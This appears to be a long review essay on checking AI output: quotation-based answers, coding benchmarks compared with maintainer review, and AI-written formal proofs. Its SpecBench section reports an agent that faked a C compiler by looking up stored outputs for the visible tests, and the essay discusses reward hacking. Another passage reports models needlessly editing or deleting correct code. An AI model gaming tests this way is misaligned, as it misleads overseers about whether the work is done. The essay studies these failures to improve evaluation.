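Quotations can protect only readers who look at them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every system, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is small and the systems date from July 2025. Ordinary users may well check even less, since these students had explicit instructions to assess accuracy.

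Placing evidence next to the answer may help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people often ignored links to outside pages but engaged more with sources shown in place, for example under a dropdown button. In the user study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated source excerpts 4.75 out of 5 for helping them judge an AI's answers, but one complained that the excerpts looked like search results and did not explain the answer.

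But an explanation can make checking worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw three relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
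|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of errors caught is ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but people who read the AI's explanation missed more than half of the errors. They were also the fastest and trusted the AI that supplied the answers more than the other groups did.

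The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its output sometimes included objections. Explanations from a model told to argue both sides might mislead people less. For answers that summarized or combined several points, people did somewhat better with the whole article than with the paragraphs, but the difference was not significant.

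*HoT* (2025) tested a milder aid, highlighting the facts that an answer takes from the question. The highlights cut people's checking time by nearly 25%, to 47 seconds. But when the answer was wrong, people with highlights recognized this only 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

### Putting quotations first

In 2026, some users proposed building AI assistants around verification. A quote-first assistant would show the relevant passage or table from the most original source it could find, with the author and date, whereas most chatbots write an answer and attach small links. The assistant could shorten the passage but not add to it. A simple program would check the wording, and the reader could see the passage in context without opening another page. For important questions, a stronger model would also search for evidence for and against the claim and quote it exactly.

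The proposal is also meant to make it harder for invented facts to spread, because every claim would come with a person who had made it and could answer for it.

The main objection to quotation is that it works only if somebody has already written the answer at a level the reader can follow. Much of what people want from a language model is explanation, synthesis or new reasoning. The film question shows that even a one-word conclusion can require going beyond quotation.

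Supporters of the idea reply that the assistant can retrieve the quotations first, write a synthesis from them, and then check the synthesis against the quotations, which stay visible beside it. The entailed system in the 2024 study worked much like this, though without a separate final check, and its citations fully supported 85% of its sentences. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies a similar rule inside a research assistant made of several AI agents. The agent that writes the report receives raw excerpts instead of another agent's summary and is instructed not to use uncited information.

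The reply is partly right, but a string match can't check the synthesis. If readers see that another model has approved it, they may become less careful, as participants did in the experiment with AI explanations. Showing the passages without a verdict would probably be safer, at least where errors could do serious harm. If the model has worked out something new, its sources can support the premises, but the reasoning needs some other check.

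### Copyright limits on quotation

An assistant designed to answer with quotations must also be allowed to quote. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the system prompts Anthropic publishes for two versions of its Claude Fable model. The prompt for the newer version, Fable 5.1, forbids reproducing lyrics, poems or "passages from books and articles", even in part, with an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Willison notes that Anthropic added the rule within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and doubts that this was a coincidence.

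Read literally, the rule forbids much of what a quote-first assistant would do. Anthropic evidently allows short extracts elsewhere, because its developer documentation, *Web search tool*, describes citations that include up to 150 characters of the source. The documentation does not give copyright as the reason for that limit.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which outlines how its models should behave, includes a broader rule, "Respect creators and their rights". According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the rule's two examples are requests for a song's lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article.

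The exact limits in consumer chatbots are harder to establish. Willison questioned Fable 5.1 and received a description of further instructions on web search and citation that Anthropic has not published. Users who have got chatbots to output their hidden instructions report limits of 15 or 25 words per source, but such output may not match the actual instructions.

Even a modest word limit can change what a quotation conveys. Clause 7 of the refund contract has 21 words, and a 15-word limit would cut off the $30 handling fee. The quotations in the 2024 study averaged 14.5 words, so the same limit would have shortened many of them, and the assistant would have had to paraphrase the rest.

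A more capable model does not solve this problem. It may choose a better passage, but reproducing that passage is no more permissible, and the model may follow its developer's limit more strictly. Licences from publishers would help, and the problem is smaller for documents that users supply, such as their own contracts. An assistant can also link to the passage on the publisher's page, but the students who tested nine chatbots seldom followed such links.

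## Expert review: code that passes its tests

Unlike a quotation, which helps only if someone reads it, a test suite can check a program that nobody has read. As agents write more code than developers can review, tests often become the only check. Several research teams have therefore studied how reliable a passing result is, either by having experienced programmers review the passing code or by running further tests on it.

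### What a test suite can check

The function below, which comes with two tests, adds a student to a class list. If the caller supplies no list, it should create an empty one.

```python
def enrol(name, roster=[]):
    roster.append(name)
    return roster

assert enrol("Ana") == ["Ana"]
assert enrol("Ben", ["Cho"]) == ["Cho", "Ben"]
```

Both tests pass, but Python creates the default list only once and reuses it. The next call without a list, `enrol("Dev")`, therefore returns Ana and Dev, which puts Ana in a class she never joined. A test that started two new classes in a row would have caught the mistake.

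More tests like these would not reveal other faults. The project may already have a class-list function that also checks for duplicates, in which case somebody has to maintain both. The code may be hard to read, or may not follow the project's conventions for names and error messages. A style checker can catch some of these faults, but only someone who knows the project can judge whether the change belongs there.

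SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, grades code by tests alone. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the model receives the users' description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. The grader then runs the tests that the human fix made pass, as well as older tests that should still pass. Brand and Denain warned that a model's change could pass all of these tests and still introduce a bug they don't cover.

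### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the benchmark's results with the judgments of project maintainers, who decide whether to merge proposed changes into a project's code. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

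The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or gave a reason for requesting more work. They knew that some changes came from humans but not which ones. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and both steps favoured the models.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

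Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The baseline is weak because it rests on only 47 changes. Sampling error alone could put the true human acceptance rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial across that range, at about 16 points with the lowest baseline and 30 with the highest.

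METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take a human less than an hour.

### Why the maintainers said no

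The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Maintainers accepted far more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its changes now passed the tests and failed only on code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Claude models.

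Better tests could have caught a rejected change that passed without solving the problem, but more tests of behaviour would not help when the code works and is badly written.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also seemed to widen, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend held for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn. Much of the trend also came from GPT-5, a late model with unusually poor style. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, which left out GPT-5, the trend shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

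The gap can also widen without the code getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 60% of the changes that pass. If one model passes 40% of the tasks and a better one passes 70%, the share of tasks with an accepted change rises from 24% to 42%, but the gap also grows, from 16 points to 28.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style faults. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the older human-written changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, study co-author Joel Becker said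 that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

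- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution need not have.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one case, users of the code checker Pylint had asked for diagrams that show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a working solution fails if it names the function anything else. In another case, the tests check for three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one.

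The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to audit. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated a year earlier.

Even so, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% on the benchmark by September 2026. That system failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Memory is a likely explanation, because OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the benchmark's problems or solutions, which are public. On a problem from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description did not spell out. An over-strict test therefore favours a model that has seen the answer over one that solves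 the problem independently.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In this audit, the engineers also looked for tests that were too lax, and chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's AI-assisted review. The same benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out.

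Over-strict tests complicate METR's result too, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests rejected a valid change. Correcting for errors at that rate barely changed the gap. But METR didn't pick those problems at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests the true rate could be higher among the hardest problems.

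### Writing code for the tests

The models in METR's study never saw the tests that graded them, but in practice an agent often does and keeps editing its code until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for JSON files (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent received a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would, without adding requirements. A reference program passed both sets.

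Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The table shows three of the programs.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database, with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler, first version (7,900 lines) | 53% | 43% |
| C compiler, final version (2,900-line table) | 97% | 0% |

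The database could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group the rows of a joined table, because the routines didn't share information about columns. Most of the failures were ordinary design weaknesses like this one that the visible tests did not expose.

The final "compiler" was a rare deliberate exploit. The agent ran the visible test programs through a real compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote code that looked up the answers. The software that managed the agent's attempts then discarded the genuine compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

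The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none reached zero. The trend was also uneven, as the agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

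Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong. Tests that combine features are harder to pass, so an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on them. When the agent could see tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had lacked information there rather than skill. For the C compiler, however, showing the agent more tests widened the gap by 25 points.

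Training against tests can make deliberate exploits more common. Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and others in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit the software that graded them. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which such training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Other automatic checks can lead to the same behaviour. Kadam had four models revise their code to satisfy a static analyzer, a program that looks for likely faults and bad style without running the code. The analyzer reported fewer problems, but a judge model rated the revised code lower for all four. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, the share of correct programs fell by as much as 10 points. That benchmark is old, and its answers were probably in the models' training data. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, the same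 revisions made no clear difference to correctness.

### The cost of code and the cost of trusting tests

METR scored the same changes in two ways, so the 24-point difference measures how far the tests overstate the value of the code. It is not a capability tax, because it doesn't show that the models lost anything by having to write code. A repair to a Python library must be code in any case. Dropping the tests would not have improved any of the changes and would only have sent the maintainers more bad ones.

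Tests impose their own capability tax when trying to pass them makes the code worse. In the C compiler example, the agent had already written a version that passed 43% of the hidden tests, but selection by visible tests replaced it with one that passed none of them. A developer can avoid much of this loss by keeping some tests hidden from the agent, without changing the form of the output.

On questions that don't call for a program, language models have often done better when required to answer in code than in free prose, which makes the tax negative. Language models used to make many arithmetic errors. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex model write a short program for each word problem, and a Python interpreter ran the program. Codex solved 72% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with about 66% when it reasoned in prose. When the team substituted much larger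 numbers, prose reasoning fell to just over 20%, while the programs still got about 61% right. The tax was about −6 points with the small numbers and −40 with the large ones. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, first released the same year, Chen, Ma and colleagues reported a similar advantage for code, averaging about 12 points across several sets of mathematical and financial questions.

The gain came from the interpreter, which did the calculation. The model still had to understand the question, and an interpreter will run a program even if it is based on a misreading. In the earlier refund example, a program that omits the $30 handling fee runs without error and returns $320, which is wrong. The interpreter's role also suggests that the advantage should shrink on simple word problems as models get better at arithmetic in prose, but last longer on calculations with thousands of steps, which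 are impractical to write out.

In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues compared writing code with reasoning in prose on 14 tasks, using six models including OpenAI's o1-preview. Code did not always beat prose, even on tasks that a program could solve. None of the methods they tried reliably got a model to choose the better approach for each task.

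A second advantage of code is that an agent can run it, read the error message and try again. Compiler feedback made the same process possible for Lean proofs in the LEAP experiments. Feedback can also help an agent recognize when to stop. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to review and fix five code changes that were already correct, with 25 runs for each model. Without outside feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 16 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest of the three, did so in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other 5. When a rule checker reported that it had found nothing to fix, all three models left the code alone in every run.

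The sample was only five changes, and the instruction to "fix" something invited edits. Still, the checker prevented damage that greater capability had not prevented. The checker raised no errors, which was the right result only because the changes were correct. An agent that stops when an incomplete test suite passes will leave the remaining faults in place.

### Reviews of late-2026 models

Nobody has repeated METR's blind review with the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes its 150 tasks, which open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed what would make them accept or reject a solution. Tests check whether the code works, other programs check whether the solution changes more than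 it should, and a language model judges style and design. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

One task is to add a function that prints every warning in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is correct, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will end up there. The maintainers treat this as a reason to reject the model's change, and no test of the current output could detect it.

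Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements than the previous version, 1.1.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

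The scores are weighted marks, so they can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates. No human reviews each solution, and Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that coding remains unsolved. Still, the results suggest that even the best models often miss requirements that a maintainer would expect them to infer. The models' scores are also further apart on the stricter version. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. This fits the finding from SpecBench that stronger models' scores fall less when the checks get harder.

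Human code falls short of these standards too. For 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had to use a reference solution that differs from the change the project merged. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code.

Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that more capable ones write code that is easier to maintain and more secure, but no more efficient. Security is still poor. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code about 40% of the time.

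Merge records from real projects often reflect very little review, so they may not be a better guide than benchmarks. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a natural experiment. In June 2026 an American export order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their changes merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

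The similar merge rates don't show that the two models write equally good code. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. More than nine in ten changes were merged with either model, so a better model had almost no room to raise the rate. OpenAI's audit also makes an 11-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro hard to interpret.

A merged change may also fail to do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen succeeded, while nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down. Of the 28 fixes whose tests the researchers could run on the old code, 17 had tests that also passed there, so those tests could not show an improvement. Some may have been meant only to confirm that the software still behaved as before. To avoid this problem, FrontierCode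 requires an agent's new tests to fail on the original code.

Faults that reviewers miss may appear later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, who followed agent-written code after it entered a project. Developers changed it less often than human-written code, but when they did, they were more often correcting a mistake than adapting the code to a new need.

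## Project records: what large formal proofs have cost

Formal proofs can cover the inputs that a test suite misses, but until recently they took so much expert labour that few software projects attempted them. In 2026 AI agents wrote several very large proofs, and some of the teams involved published how much text, time or computation the proofs required.

### Verification burden and the seL4 kernel

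Verification burden is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with ordinary testing. If an agent uses 2,000 tokens to write a function and 30,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 15. Effort can also be measured in person-years, dollars or lines of text, as long as both measurements use the same unit.

The standard example of proof work done by humans is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Programming it took about 4 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, or five times as much work. The ratio is much higher when measured in lines. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009 and the proof had 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

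The two ratios differ because a line of proof took less time to write than a line of the kernel. At 220 working days a year, the programmers averaged about 10 lines of C a day and the proof engineers about 45 lines of Isabelle. The time per line of kernel code includes design work, while many lines of a proof are routine steps. Part of the 20 person-years also went into tools and libraries that later proofs could reuse, so verifying a second kernel should have taken less work.

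The ratio also varies between projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts it at 8 lines of proof per line of code for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

Line counts are an even worse measure of cost when a model writes the proof, because it can easily produce long, repetitive arguments. Tokens or dollars would be better, but calculating a ratio requires the cost of both the proof and the program, and the large AI projects have mostly verified programs that other people had already written.

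Direct comparisons between human and AI labour are also rare. In July 2025, blockchain engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction accepted in a model of their system can pay its fee. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* suggests that AI agents could now do more than 95% of such a proof. This figure is an informed guess, since nobody repeated the work.

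### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest record so far, which comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. The two companies avoided most of the work of writing specifications by starting from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a software library. A tool runs it on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries.

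Every fuzz test implies a specification, namely that no input should make the program crash. The team turned this into a theorem as follows:

1. They compiled the test and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple, openly published instruction set.
2. They stated that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
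3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the statement.

The theorem covers every possible input under 64 MB. There are too many for a fuzzer to do more than sample them, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 test programs from 123 libraries and took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports a total length of about 180 million lines. That averages about 750,000 lines per test program, several times the length of the whole seL4 proof. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) describes one program with 18,000 instructions whose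 proof takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

The seL4 proof also established much more, since it showed that the kernel does what its specification says, whereas most of these proofs show only that a program does not crash. An image decoder that turned every photograph black would still satisfy a no-crash theorem. So the 180 million lines reflect both how much Claude proved and how wordy machine-written proofs about machine code are.

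The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz test calls.
- It assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux and the processor behave.
- It applies to one compiled program. Compiling the same source for a phone or an ordinary server produces different instructions, which would need a new proof.

Some proofs cover a repaired version of the library, because Claude found and patched bugs first. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also proved the stronger theorem that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for a compressed data format. The method can therefore prove more than the absence of crashes when a written specification already exists.

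### Signal's code and the lines people must trust

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used its system AlphaProof Code to verify more demanding properties, this time of the library behind the messaging app Signal. The theorems concern secrecy and authentication, including that the protocol becomes secure again after an attacker has stolen a user's keys. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof.

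Lean's kernel checks those lines, so nobody needs to read them. But people have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor executes instructions. These are three times the length of seL4's C code. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued for proofs partly because people need to understand only a few hundred lines of checking code, but for real machine code, the specification and the machine model add far more.

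Humans also guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. The security firm Zellic likewise combined AI models with expert guidance to verify a complete program for x86, the processor family used in most desktop computers and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Verifying compiled code requires this modelling, but it removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct, as proofs about source code usually do.

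### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard began formalizing a proof in Lean in 2024, and its members expected the work to take years. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents finished a Lean proof in 11 days.

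Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a formal proof of 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At an example price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost about $150,000, excluding input.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally told the AI agents what to work on next. Dozens of agents worked in parallel. Before an agent tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

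The agents' forecasts were poor. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish proving Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, but they finished it that evening.

Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and shows which ones still need proofs, much as LEAP does on a smaller scale. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse theorems.

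Six billion tokens is about 570 for each line that was not automatically generated boilerplate. A line of Lean seldom takes more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the computation must have gone into reasoning, checking and discarded attempts. The six billion total also appears to exclude the earlier failures, though these supplied about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem was well suited to this treatment because its statement is simple. The statement involves only whole numbers and exponents, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib. If an agent had misdefined a modular curve partway through the proof, the final theorem would still be true because the kernel had checked every step. But the mistake would matter to someone who wanted to reuse the theorems about modular curves.

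### How much longer is a formal proof?

The 13 million lines of Lean come to about 100,000 per page of Wiles's 129-page paper. This ratio greatly overstates the expansion, because the agents had to prove results that Wiles could cite but Mathlib lacks. These included the cases the agents needed of three deep theorems, one by Mazur, one by Ribet, and one by Langlands and Tunnell, along with much of the underlying theory.

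About 2.5 million of the lines are also boilerplate, and nobody has condensed the rest into a form that Mathlib would accept. A fairer calculation would divide the other 10.5 million lines by all the pages the agents had to formalize. If there were 3,000 pages, for instance, that would be 3,500 lines per page.

A textbook gives a cleaner ratio of formal to informal text because it proves most of what it uses. In January 2026 Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, reported that coding agents had formalized much of the general topology in a well-known textbook by James Munkres. They wrote about 160,000 lines for some 240 pages, or roughly 660 lines per page. The agents worked in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, so they could not rely on having seen many examples of its language. They wrote about 130,000 of the lines in two weeks, for about $100 in subscription fees.

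Anthropic's researchers also ran a cheaper project, in which agents using three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. So formalizing a major theorem no longer requires a laboratory's budget, at least when a clear prose proof already exists.

### What verified programs give up

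A program written to suit a proof may lose speed or features that its users want. Signal's library avoided this because AlphaProof Code verified it unmodified. In other projects, engineers had to change either the program or what they set out to prove about it.

Linux includes a Rust version of Binder, the driver that lets programs on an Android phone communicate. Engineers at the verification firm Runtime Verification wanted to prove properties of it using Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Binder uses unions, which store different kinds of value in the same piece of memory, and Aeneas does not support them. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes how the engineers rewrote that part of the code for the proof and added checks that its memory layout matches the kernel's. The real driver keeps its unions and its speed, but the theorem is about the rewritten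 code and covers only the part that decodes incoming data.

An engineer at the security firm zkSecurity has AI agents write programs directly in RISC-V assembly language rather than in C or Rust, together with Lean proofs that the programs are correct. The programs run inside systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a computation was done correctly, where errors are very hard to trace. This approach removes the need to trust a compiler, but the same program will not run on another type of processor. The idea dates from 2013, and the engineer had wanted to try it for about ten years but was put off by the labour of writing proofs by hand.

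A program written in Lean is easier to prove things about, but it depends on Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in that runtime. The proof was valid, but it did not cover the runtime. In these accounts, the clearest loss is in what the proof covers, and speed is a lesser concern.

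### Claude Code on CLEVER

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems that tests every stage of producing a verified program. Given an English description, a model has to write a Lean specification, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem.

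*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), first released in May 2026 as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested three coding agents that could use Lean's compiler and search its library. The paper reports arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding.

| Agent | Program proved against a sound reference (of 78) | Program proved against the agent's own valid specification (of 157) | Success by CLEVER's own test (of 161) |
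|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 70 (90%) | 151 (96%) | 59 (37%) |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 72 (92%) | 142 (90%) | 56 (35%) |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 53 (68%) | 118 (75%) | 35 (22%) |

The agents still fail most problems by CLEVER's own test, but the two stronger agents prove about nine programs in ten when the specification is valid. Strong models solve nearly all of the ordinary programming problems that CLEVER is based on, so the capability tax on these short functions is probably small. The agents judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results.

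In 21 of the reference specifications, the author had misinterpreted the English description. The commonest mistake in the Lean itself, found in 15, was to write "and" where the author meant "if … then". For the refund contract, a correct specification might state

days ≥ 14 → refund = 0.8 × price − 30.

With "and" in place of the arrow, it requires days ≥ 14 for every possible input. No program can satisfy that, because some customers will cancel late.

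Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. In 34 cases, Claude proved a program correct against a faulty specification, and this happened more often when the fault had made the specification too weak. Comparing two independently written specifications caught most of the errors. In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the English description allowed a different reading. Asking Claude for every reasonable reading barely helped, as only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the reference.

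### A contest in which entrants could choose

Most of these projects required a formal proof from the start, but the Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, let participants choose the form of their submissions. It consisted of eight research-level questions in number theory, whose proofs the organizers had not published, and two open conjectures. The organizers preferred formal proofs, then computer algebra, then prose.

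Of the 137 submissions on the eight questions, 54 contained a correct prose proof and 25 contained correct code, which always included Lean. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that the first correct solutions to three questions had no Lean, while those to the other five included correct Lean. However, their count of verdicts shows no correct code for two of those five, so the true number may be three rather than five.

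So even where the organizers favoured Lean, prose proofs sometimes came first. This is weak evidence about the effort of formalizing, because the entrants were self-selected and may have started at different times. The submissions without code had the highest share of correct prose proofs, but 15 of those 17 came from two people.

Entrants who chose prose left more of the checking to the organizers. The contest received 4,802 pages of prose proofs, and mathematicians had to review the arguments in full. For a Lean submission, a reviewer only had to confirm that the code compiled, used no unproved assumptions and stated the right theorem. When AI models graded the prose proofs without help, 7.1% of their verdicts passed a proof in which the human reviewer had found faults. A more elaborate grading procedure cut this to 4.9%, but raised the share of correct proofs that the models rejected from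 28% to 36%.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

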